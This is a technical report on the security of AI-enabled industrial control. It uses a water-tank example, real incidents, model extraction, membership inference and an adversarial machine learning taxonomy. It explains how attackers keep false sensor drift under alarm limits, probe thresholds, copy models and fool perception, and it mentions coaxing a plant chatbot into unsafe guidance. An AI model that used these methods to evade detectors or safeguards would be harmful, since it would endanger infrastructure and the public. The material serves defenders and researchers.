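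On average across the four levels of access, the false data evaded the learned detectors 84.28% of the time. It evaded two conventional residual tests at similar rates, 83.45% and 86.02%. The attacks distorted the control centre's view of where the load was by an average of 22.31%. On a combined score for stealth and impact, the new method reached 18.69%, against 5.61% for the best of seven existing attacks.

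These figures come from a simulation of a transmission grid run by the attack's designers, so they do not give a detection rate for water plants or factories. They are still a serious reason for caution about detectors' high scores on older attacks. Islam and colleagues point out that a detector's robustness depends on the attacks its developers used to train and test it.

At the water tank, a learned model could be most useful for predicting demand. If it predicted the morning peak well enough to halve the cumulative-sum allowance to 0.5 cm, an attacker would need more than 180 readings, or about three hours, to build up a hidden error of 1 m, instead of an hour and a half. This gain depends on the integrity of the model's inputs, because an attacker who could also falsify the demand data could make the drift look like high morning demand.

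## Availability: timing, lost control and safe shutdown

Availability in a control loop means that data arrive before a deadline set by the physical process. An attacker who cannot forge a sensor reading may still be able to stop it from arriving. The controller then works from old information, or the equipment keeps following an old command, while the process continues to change.

### Deadlines and delay

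The deadline for a control command depends on how quickly the process can reach a harmful state and how long the equipment takes to respond. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second and, braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 16 metres, which it covers in about 1.2 seconds. Sensing, computing and sending the brake command all have to fit into that time. At 80 km/h the braking distance is 35 metres, so the car could not stop in time even if it started braking immediately.

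A protective relay has far less time. It detects a fault on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line before the fault current damages equipment.

| Machine | Assumptions | Time left for sensing, computing and communication |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | The line must be dead within five cycles of a 50 Hz supply (100 ms), and the breaker needs three of them to open | 40 ms |
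| Car | 50 km/h, obstacle 30 m ahead | About 1.2 s |
| Water tank | Level at 3.0 m, pump running, float switch at 3.6 m | 10 min |

These budgets are illustrative round numbers, not limits from a standard. CISA and its partners note that timing requirements vary widely between sectors. A network delay of 200 milliseconds would make the relay useless and use up a sixth of the car's time budget, but it would not matter at the tank.

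A late command can do more harm than a lost one. If a controller adjusts a tank's inlet valve once a minute, each correction might shift the level by 1.5 times the error in the last reading, in the opposite direction. With fresh readings, a level that starts 10 cm too high has successive errors of 10, −5, 2.5 and −1.25 cm, and the error soon disappears. If every reading is a minute old, the errors are 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25 cm, and the swings keep growing. If the corrections never arrived and inflow matched demand, the level would stay 10 cm too high.

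The tank in this report has a simple on-off pump, so a constant delay makes the level swing more widely, but the swings don't keep growing. If every "on" and "off" command arrives five minutes late, the level overshoots by 30 cm each way and moves between 1.7 m and 3.3 m. To prevent stale commands from switching the pump at the wrong moment, its receiver could check the time on each command and discard old ones. The pump would then need a rule for what to do without a command.

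### Control under denial of service

In a denial-of-service attack on a control loop, the attacker blocks messages, for example by jamming a radio link. Engineers often model ordinary message loss as random, but an attacker can choose the worst moments. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) therefore assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy except a limit on the total time communication can be down. Their 2015 version of the theory also limits how often interruptions can begin.

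Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, restate the two limits. For any period from time s to time t, let n(s,t) be the number of interruptions that begin in it and |Ξ(s,t)| the total time for which communication is down. Then

n(s,t) ≤ η + (t − s)/τ_D

|Ξ(s,t)| ≤ κ + (t − s)/T

Over a long period, interruptions begin at most once every τ_D on average and take up at most 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow short bursts that exceed these averages.

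Let Δ be the time between attempts to send a reading. If the equipment holds its last command during an interruption, and Δ is short enough for the loop to work without an attack, the system remains stable when

1/T + Δ/τ_D < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

A stable process stays within bounds and settles once noise and outside disturbances die down. The second term on the left is included because even a momentary interruption can destroy a message, and the controller then has to wait up to Δ for another. On the right, ω₁ reflects how fast the loop removes errors while data arrive, and ω₂ reflects how fast errors can grow when data do not arrive. If errors shrink twice as fast as they can grow, the right-hand side is two-thirds.

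Now suppose the tank's sensor sends a reading every minute, and an attacker blocks the link half the time, starting a new interruption every five minutes on average. The left-hand side is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which exceeds the limit of two-thirds, so the theorem no longer guarantees stability.

Feng and Tesi showed that a better controller can raise the limit to 1. This controller uses a model of the process to estimate missing readings, and resets the estimate whenever a real reading arrives. No design can guarantee more, because at 1 the attacker can block every message, either by jamming continuously or by timing a brief pulse to hit each one.

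Below that limit, the longest gap between successful messages is Q + Δ, where

Q = (κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D).

With κ at 2 minutes and η at 1 minute, the attack on the tank gives Q = 3/0.3 = 10 minutes, so up to 11 minutes may pass between readings. If the last reading was just under 3.0 m and the pump keeps running, the level can rise by 66 cm and trip the float switch. Stability alone does not keep a process inside its safe range. If the attacker could block the link only 40% of the time, the longest gap would be 8.5 minutes and the level would stay below the switch.

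The better controller must be beside the equipment or have a dedicated line to it. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2017) studies a cheaper arrangement for a distant controller, in which each message contains a sequence of future commands that the equipment stores and follows during an interruption. The system remains stable if the stored commands cover more than ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂) of the longest gap. For an 11-minute gap and the ratio used above, they must cover more than 3 minutes 40 seconds. At the tank, with the level at 2.5 m and rising, the controller could send commands for the pump to run for another 8 minutes 20 seconds and then stop. If the town drew 0.04 cubic metres a second instead of the expected 0.05, the level would reach 3.1 m, a tolerable error.

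All these guarantees depend on a limit that the defender may be unable to enforce. They are useful against a jammer that staff can find and remove, but of little use if the attacker breaks the communication equipment, because that interruption lasts until someone repairs or replaces it.

### Safe states at the water tank

A machine that loses contact with its controller needs a safe state, such as stopped or switched off. The right state for the tank's pump depends on which harm the operator most wants to prevent.

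| Pump's rule when commands stop | Level and pump when contact fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep doing the last thing commanded | 3.0 m, pump on | The float switch stops the pump after 10 min; without it, the tank overflows after 16 min 40 s |
| Switch off | 2.0 m, pump about to start | The tank reaches its low limit after 25 min |
| Run and rest for 16 min 40 s in turn | 2.0 m, pump about to start | With usual demand, the level keeps moving between 2.0 m and 3.0 m |

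Switching off protects the street from flooding, but the town may soon be without a dependable supply, including for fighting fires. A state that is safe for one hazard can interrupt service and create another hazard. The timer is a crude workaround. If demand is 10% above normal, the level falls a little further with each cycle but takes more than four hours to reach the low limit, which may be long enough for someone to drive to the site. The float switch is still necessary because unusually low demand would make the level rise slowly.

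### The attacks on Polish energy plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, an attacker cut the communication links of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, the attacker damaged remote terminal units at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. These units carry measurements and commands between a site and the grid operator. Operators could no longer remotely monitor or control the farms, which normally have no staff on site, but the farms kept generating electricity.

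The grid remained stable, and CERT Polska says it would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. However, the attacker had enough access to create a risk that generation would stop. In two cases the attacker also disabled protection and control relays. The attacker gave some communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses, which slowed repairs. A site can therefore appear healthy to customers even when its operator has lost control of it and part of its protection may be gone.

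Security software blocked malware meant to destroy the data on computers at a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers.

The attacker did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attacker put several PLCs into stop mode and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them or changing their programs. A steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own use shut down. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together, but staff reacted quickly and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

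At about 7:30 a.m., the staff began resetting the PLCs to their factory settings and loading backup copies of the control programs. The attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repair. The reset also erased the PLCs' logs. A stopped turbine is easier to notice than a forged reading, but operators may not know what caused it. The plant had first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way, and CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day.

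CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. The farms maintained their output despite losing control. The smaller plant lost machinery but kept supplying its customers, largely because it had backup programs and staff who knew how to use them.

### Triton and the loss of protection

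A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors and controllers that halts an industrial process when conditions become dangerous. It does the same job as the tank's float switch, but uses computers that an attacker can reprogram. In August 2017, malware called Triton attacked such a system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, describes Triton as a tool for making safety systems stop working or work unsafely.

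The attacker got into an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the safety controllers. Each controller's duplicate processing units compared their program code. When the comparison failed, some controllers went into their safe state and shut the plant down. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reported that FireEye, the security company that investigated, concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

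The refinery lost production because its protection worked. If the attacker's changes had passed the check, production could have continued without dependable protection, and the staff might not have noticed until an emergency. Operators therefore need to monitor a safety system's availability separately from the plant's. At the tank, a stuck or disconnected float switch has no effect on an ordinary day, so the operator can find the fault only by testing the switch, for example by lifting the float by hand and checking that the pump stops.

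### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A system can become unavailable without being attacked. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets, with some stopping in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, before bringing them back to its depots in waves.

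An example with invented figures shows how such a backlog can form. If a team can answer 10 requests a minute and receives 8, hardly anyone waits. If requests rise to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next has to wait six minutes. Staffing based on ordinary days is adequate only if cars rarely need help at the same time, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

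Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed on an empty road, but at a busy intersection it obstructs traffic, possibly including an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may not account for this order.

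Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, but leaves more decisions to the software. Waymo gave no figures for how long cars had waited, so its account does not show how much spare capacity would have been enough.

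### What AI adds

An AI model can add delay to a control loop, and running the model in the cloud adds a network that the plant operator does not control. CISA and its partners warn of slow data transmission in cloud-based control systems, and of AI systems that cannot meet a plant's timing requirements. They consider this more serious when the AI takes an active part in control. At the tank, a late demand forecast does no immediate harm because the PLC already has switching levels to use. If the model switched the pump directly, the pump would not receive the model's commands when the cloud connection failed.

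The average response time is a poor measure of whether a control loop is safe, because a single late answer can make the loop fail. Suppose a car's software needs ten answers a second from a model, and 99.9% of them arrive on time. The car still misses 36 deadlines an hour. Isolated misses may be harmless if the car can use the previous answer, but several in a row could be dangerous on a busy street.

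False alarms reduce availability when they lead people or software to stop equipment that is working properly. The nine agencies advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of genuine events. A detector that checks the tank once a minute and gives a false alarm once in every thousand checks will produce about 525 false alarms a year. If there is one real attack in that year, almost every alarm is false. Stopping the pump at each alarm will often interrupt the supply needlessly, but an operator who has learned to ignore the alarms will probably ignore the real one too.

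AI can also weaken the staff's ability to take over. If a model has chosen the tank's switching levels for several years, new operators may never have learned how the town's demand varies. The agencies recommend that staff keep practising the skills needed to take over and learn to check a model's output by other means, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. For example, an operator can hear whether the pump is running without relying on the network.

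### Fallback and manual operation

The agencies' main rule for fallback is that any process using AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum acceptable level of model performance. They should also update their safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Contracts with suppliers should let operators switch AI features off.

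Under the guidance, each operator chooses the numbers. At the tank, a sensible rule might be to ignore the model if its latest proposal is more than 15 minutes old or its demand forecasts have been wrong by more than 20% for an hour. The PLC would then return to 2.0 m and 3.0 m. If the PLC also failed, someone at the site would have to operate the pump by hand, with the float switch still in place.

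Under manual operation with usual demand, a person would have to switch the pump every 16 minutes 40 seconds, or about 173 times in 48 hours. Letting the level move between 1.0 m and 3.5 m would reduce this to about 69 times but leave smaller margins. A utility with one such tank could arrange shifts, but one with 50 sites might not have enough trained people.

Few organisations appear ready for this. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) gives this figure in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, its summary of *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their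 service going. The figure also reflects what respondents believed about their own organisations, and a drill lasting longer than 48 hours would be a better test.

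## Confidentiality: process data, models and the people nearby

Engineers who protect physical equipment often rank confidentiality below availability and integrity. Losing availability stops a plant, and losing integrity may make it do something dangerous, but an outsider who reads the level in a water tank doesn't change how the plant operates. This ranking is reasonable for a single reading but harder to defend for a month of readings, drawings of the pump station, or recordings of the people who work there.

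Reading the data can still help an attacker prepare a later attack, as Teixeira and colleagues point out. In the slow-drift attack on the tank, the attacker stayed hidden at 1.1 cm a reading by knowing the cumulative-sum alarm's 1 cm allowance and 10 cm limit. Without those numbers, the attacker has to guess. A drift of 2 cm a reading sets off the alarm at the tenth reading, when the error is only 20 cm. A drift of 0.5 cm a reading never sets it off, but takes 200 readings to reach an error of 1 m, compared with 91 at 1.1 cm.

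According to Anand and colleagues, studies of stealthy attacks commonly assume that the attacker already knows the process, the controller, the detector and the alarm threshold, which is a useful worst case but may not match practice. The assumption leaves out the work of learning these details, and confidentiality can make that work slower and riskier for the attacker.

### What there is to steal

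CISA and its partners divide operational technology data into engineering configuration data and ephemeral data. Engineering configuration data include network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences. They have lasting value because a plant may keep the same pipes and controllers for decades. Ephemeral data are measurements such as voltage, pressure and flow, which soon lose their value for control. AI-enabled machines add the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and often recordings from cameras, microphones and laser scanners.

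| Information | Example at the tank | How long it stays useful | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering configuration | A drawing of the float switch and its wiring | Until someone rebuilds the station | Learn that one switch is the only protection against overflow |
| Measurements | Level and pump status every minute | Minutes for control, years for patterns | Replay a pump cycle or work out the town's demand |
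| Model and thresholds | The demand model's weights; the 10 cm alarm limit | Until retraining or retuning | Try out false readings without touching the plant |
| Recordings | Video of staff visiting the site | As long as the routine lasts | Identify staff and choose a time when nobody is there |

Measurements can reveal things that no sensor measures directly. If the pump is running and the level rises by 4.8 cm a minute, the tank is gaining 0.04 cubic metres a second. The pump supplies 0.10, so the town must be using 0.06. If one factory accounts for much of that demand, a month of such calculations would show its shifts and holidays.

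Deleting old measurements may not eliminate this risk. The nine agencies warn that data used to train or update a model may become accessible through the model, or remain stored in it statistically for longer. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts past readings well. If water use drops every Friday at two o'clock because the factory closes, the model learns the drop and retains it after the readings are deleted. The vendor may then install copies of the model elsewhere. Collecting the measurements in one place for training also creates a target, because an attacker could use them to plan a more precise physical attack.

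### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker does not have to steal a model's files to get a working copy. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) sets out the usual method, called model extraction. The attacker collects or invents a set of inputs X, sends them to the model and records its answers Y. The attacker then trains a copy, F_s, to make its disagreement with those answers as small as possible:

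F_s = arg min E[L(F_s(X), Y)]

Here L measures the disagreement for one query, and E averages it over queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that the copy can have a different internal design from the original. The attacker tests the copy on queries held back from training, and can choose further queries where the copy is uncertain. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, which helps an attacker who wants to exploit them.

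The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how complicated it is. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* allows 500 in its experiments, but copying a simple model takes far fewer. If the tank's demand forecast were a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, 21 well-chosen queries with exact answers would reveal the whole formula.

An attacker can work out a threshold from yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose the attacker knows that the mismatch threshold for the plain alarm at the tank lies between 0 and 64 cm. By testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the attacker can locate the actual threshold of 5 cm to within a millimetre in ten tests. Five of those tests would set off the alarm on the live system, so the attacker would rather run them on a copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an attacker can analyse a copy offline, free of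 the original's access controls and usage limits.

The attacker also needs suitable inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies attacks by the data available to the attacker. Extraction is easiest with data similar to the original training data and hardest with no real data, when the attacker has to generate artificial inputs. Stolen plant measurements therefore also make the model easier to copy.

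A limit on queries slows the attacker down. At one query an hour, 500 queries take almost three weeks, but 21 take less than a day. The limit would also frustrate an operator who wanted to compare several pumping plans before a storm. The vendor could instead add small errors to the answers, but *Neural Honeytrace* describes attackers who average the answers to slightly altered versions of the same input. If each answer has an independent random error of about 5%, averaging 25 answers reduces the error to about 1%, while an operator who asks once gets the full 5%.

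### Testing what a model learned from

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, applied it to models that predict future readings from past ones. Their attacker can request forecasts, knows how the developer trained the model and has data similar to the training set, but cannot see the model's weights.

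In one of their attacks, the attacker first trains several "shadow" models in the same way as the target, some with the record and some without it. Every model then makes a forecast for the period covered by the record, and the attacker measures the errors. The final step compares the target's errors, s, with those of the two groups:

score = p(s | record included) / p(s | record left out)

The attacker estimates each probability density by fitting a bell curve to that group's errors. A score above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data.

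Suppose the tank's vendor may have trained its model on a factory's water-use record. Shadow models trained with that record have an average error of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Those trained without it have an average error of 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The vendor's model has an error of 2.5%, which gives a score of about 3.7. Three independent records with the same result would give a score of about 50, but records from one factory are rarely independent.

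Johansson and colleagues tested their attacks on electricity-use records and recordings of brain activity. When the attacker had a collection of records from one user, the attacks often identified users in the training data without error. The models leaked more when they forecast further ahead and when the training data covered fewer users. A model that made long forecasts and was trained on a handful of industrial customers would therefore be worrying.

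Robots can leak training data through their movements. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next action. They trained the models on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks and kept the other half for comparison. They report AUC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

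For single steps, the attacker compared the model's action with the one in the demonstration. The average AUC was 0.92 for the OpenVLA model and 0.97 for the π0-fast model. For whole demonstrations, the attacker only had to measure how smoothly the model's successive actions followed one another, which gave an average AUC of 0.999 on OpenVLA. Peng and colleagues link the leakage to training these models with many passes over small sets of demonstrations.

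These are high scores, but the attacker needs the demonstration's images and instruction to run the test. The test can confirm a suspicion about that recording, but it cannot reproduce an unknown one. When Peng and colleagues replaced the original instruction with a generic one, a test based on the model's confidence did no better than guessing on OpenVLA.

False matches can also outnumber correct ones when few of the candidates were in the training data. The single-step test on OpenVLA found about 70% of training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 candidates had been in the training data, it would flag about 70 correctly and 99 wrongly. The test could still help the owner of a set of demonstrations find out whether a developer had used them without permission.

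### Explanations that reveal structure

A security tool can leak a plant's design by explaining its conclusions. Suppose an office analyst asks whether an intruder on the vendor's link could flood the street below the tank. A complete answer would mention that the float switch also has to fail, which would reveal that the switch exists.

*AWARE-RG* (Bashir, Podder and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this situation. The tool uses a resiliency graph, a map that connects the steps of a computer attack to the equipment faults they could cause. An analyst describes a possible attack, and the tool explains why the attack would or would not lead to physical harm. IT staff and plant engineers are each supposed to see only the details their own work requires.

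The threat model assumes a malicious analyst with a valid login who knows how the tool works but not what is in its graph. The analyst can ask any number of questions and adapt each one to earlier answers. Three attacks are possible:

- In semantic mapping, the analyst words a step ambiguously so that the tool matches it to the wrong action and gives misleading advice. This attacks integrity.
- In repair probing, the analyst leaves steps out of a proposed attack and notes which ones the tool fills in. Repeating this could reveal how the hidden parts of the plant depend on one another.
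- In explanation inference, the analyst compares answers to find out what other staff can see, and therefore which stages of an attack they would miss.

The tool filters each answer according to the analyst's role. An IT analyst might learn that an attack "impairs process control", but not which valve would close. The filter does not take earlier questions into account, so asking more questions does not give the analyst access to more terms. To defend against semantic mapping, a human expert checks how the tool has interpreted each question.

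Bashir and colleagues tried the tool on a model of an Algerian liquefied natural gas plant's flare system, which burns off gas. They found no terms from outside the analyst's permitted view in 300 outputs from 100 queries, or in the responses to ten hostile queries. But they checked only for forbidden terms, not for what a reader could infer from the sentences, and their guarantee does not cover analysts who pool their answers.

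They also tested stricter secrecy by removing the short summaries of the other department's side, which left the tool with no valid explanation for 34 of the 100 queries. An analyst who doesn't even know that an attack affects the process may be unable to judge whether the attack matters.

### A humanoid robot's data transmissions

A mobile robot can collect information about people who never agreed to use it. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. He intercepted its outgoing data just before the robot encrypted it. In ten minutes on 9 September 2025, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 bytes to another. He traced both servers to China.

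The messages Mayoral-Vilches captured were about 4.5 kilobytes each. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, its joint positions, a list of running software, and processor and memory use. The robot was set to send a status report every five minutes. He found no privacy notice, request for consent or way to opt out.

The evidence is weaker for his claim that the robot is a covert surveillance platform. Its software continuously captured sound from its microphones and included a component that could stream video to the cloud, with no light or sound to warn people nearby. This shows that the robot could be used for covert surveillance, but the contents he lists from the intercepted messages are status data, not sound or pictures.

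The amount of data supports the same reading, since the larger total averages about 2.5 kilobits a second, far too little for continuous video. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for that connection. Over ten minutes, that rate would produce about 77 megabytes, some 400 times the reported total, so it may describe short bursts. The capture lasted only ten minutes, and the robot could still send recordings at other times.

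Unitree disputes the broader account. In Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it. It said that connected robots send basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region, and that it does not collect private or sensitive data without consent. In a statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for the security and network problems that users had reported.

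Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, later checked the updates, and its *Insecure Humanoids* says periodic status data still went to servers in China. The two sides may partly be describing different settings, since the G1's configuration file lists one server address for China and another as the default. But joint positions and a list of running software seem to go beyond "basic data" on health.

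An outside test could settle much of this. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises reporting by Tech Times, found no independent audit of the whole platform that had resolved the dispute. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, notes that the public evidence comes mainly from two studies that nobody has replicated at scale. It adds that motor and movement data can also be sensitive, because over time they reveal routines and, indirectly, a building's layout. A hospital therefore has reason to control the robot's status reports even if no recordings leave the robot.

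### Keeping data on site and sending them one way

The simplest protection is to keep data on site. CIIRC recommends putting the G1 on an isolated network with no direct internet access, running speech and vision models on a nearby computer, and passing approved traffic through a monitored gateway. Taking the robot fully offline gives the strongest assurance, but the owner loses remote management, online updates and some AI functions. Rewriting the firmware could stop unwanted transmissions, but it would void the warranty and leave the owner to maintain the software.

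When data must go to a vendor, a contract offers only limited protection. CISA and its partners recommend agreeing with the vendor on where it will store the data and how it will encrypt them. But they also warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders, even against the customer's interests.

The agencies encourage "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the OT network. But an ordinary network connection can still carry replies. A data diode makes the flow physically one-way. On a fibre-optic link, it has only a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the outside end, so nothing can travel back, whatever software an attacker controls.

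A diode also blocks acknowledgements, so the plant gets no confirmation that a message arrived. The tank could send each reading three times. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being lost, all three would be lost once in a million readings, or about once every two years. The model's proposals could not return over the link, so an operator would have to enter them by hand. Entering one proposal a day is little work, but the diode rules out direct control from the cloud.

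A data diode that sends data out of the plant mainly protects the plant's integrity and availability. It also stops outsiders from using the link to search the plant for more data. But the vendor still receives every measurement sent, and so does anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. It adds random noise to a calculation M so that, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

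Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the score in a membership test based on that result cannot exceed about 1.11, whatever method the attacker uses.

Suppose the utility publishes the town's hourly water use, normally 180 cubic metres, and no household uses more than 1 cubic metre in an hour. A standard method is to add noise with an average size equal to the largest individual contribution divided by ε. With ε = 0.1, the average noise is 10 cubic metres, or about 6% of the total. To protect a factory that might use 60 cubic metres, the average noise would have to be 600, more than three times the town's normal use. The method therefore can't hide a dominant customer without making the published total too inaccurate to use.

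Repeated publication weakens the guarantee. Over 24 hourly figures, a household's ε adds up to 2.4, and the limit on the score rises from 1.11 to about 11. The noise should also not be added to the readings that the PLC uses, because noise of 10 cubic metres corresponds to 20 cm of water in the tank.

### Control on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects a reading on its way to a controller, but the controller has to decrypt it before using it. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations on data that stay encrypted. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to a power k multiplies the hidden number by k:

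Enc(a) · Enc(b) → a + b

Enc(a)^k → k · a

The arrows show the result after decryption. The controller for the inlet valve described earlier makes a correction of 1.5 times the error in the level. The sensor encrypts an error of 10 cm and sends it to the controller. Paillier works with whole numbers, so the controller uses 15 instead of 1.5 and raises the encrypted error to the fifteenth power. The valve's receiver, which has the secret key, decrypts the result as 150 and divides by ten to get a correction of 15 cm. The controller could run in a vendor's cloud without the vendor learning the level or the correction.

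The method suits controllers that only add readings and multiply them by fixed numbers. The tank's own PLC has to check whether the level has reached 3.0 m, a comparison that Paillier encryption alone cannot make. If a controller stores a value between steps and scales it up by ten each time to avoid decimals, the value gains a digit at every step and has to be reset or rescaled before it becomes too large.

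Encryption also adds delay, which, like network delay, is a far bigger problem for a protective relay than for the tank. It can also hide traffic from the plant's own defenders.

An attacker can also exploit the property that makes encrypted control possible. With Paillier, anyone who has the public key can encrypt a number, so an intruder on the network could multiply the encrypted reading by an encrypted −50 and lower it by 50 cm without learning its value. To prevent this, the sensor and controller need to authenticate their messages as well as encrypt them. Even then, a compromised controller could calculate a harmful command and send it to the valve without decrypting any readings.

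## Attacks on the AI component

An attacker may be able to make an AI model produce a harmful command without breaking into the computer that runs it, by changing the scene in front of its camera, the data it learns from or the text it reads. The model runs normally but computes a wrong answer. Encryption and passwords do little to prevent this, because the attack arrives through inputs that the model is supposed to accept.

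### How NIST sorts the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's widely used vocabulary for these attacks. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or an agent's actions. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Meaning in the taxonomy | Example at the water tank | Closest classical goal |
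|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Disrupting other users' timely and reliable access to the system | Inputs that slow the demand model until its forecasts arrive too late | Availability |
| Integrity violation | Making the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants | A false weather report that leads the model to propose filling to 5.0 m | Integrity, in a wider sense |
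| Privacy compromise | Obtaining restricted information about the model, its training data or other data it can reach | Working out a factory's shifts from the forecasts | Confidentiality |
| Misuse enablement (generative AI only) | Getting round restrictions that the system's owner has set | An employee talks the plant's chatbot into explaining how to disable the float switch | None |

Availability keeps its usual meaning. The field uses "privacy" to mean confidentiality, which covers a company's secret model weights as well as personal data. A classical integrity violation is an unauthorised change to information, but the taxonomy applies the term to failures in the model's behaviour. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and a car's model misreads the sign, the taxonomy counts an integrity violation, even though nobody altered any data in the car and its camera recorded the sticker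 accurately.

Misuse does not fit well under confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, an employee may have permission to use a chatbot that nobody has tampered with or blocked, and still get a harmful answer that its owner had tried to prevent.

An attacker's goal is a poor guide to the method. Hidden instructions in a document, for example, appear in the taxonomy under availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also classify attacks by what the attacker can control, such as training data, the model itself, its inputs, its source code or web pages that it will read. This classification is more useful to defenders, who can often restrict access to a training archive but can't change what an attacker wants.

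The taxonomy covers neither attacks on the platform, which it treats as ordinary cybersecurity, nor errors that involve no attacker. According to the taxonomy, the machine-learning methods in common use have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Most defences are in use because they have worked so far, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Signs and objects that mislead perception

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make a model err. Imagine a simple program that looks for stop signs by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. It reports a sign if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture scores 1.5. Now change every pixel by 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the total. The score falls by

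10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

and the program no longer reports a sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.02. Real neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker can use the same principle by finding out how each part of an image affects the output and pushing all the parts in the harmful direction.

An attacker on a street can alter physical objects but can't directly edit the pixels in the camera's image. A printed sticker can greatly change a small area, but it has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works well on average across these conditions. If the target's model is secret, the attacker designs the pattern on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target.

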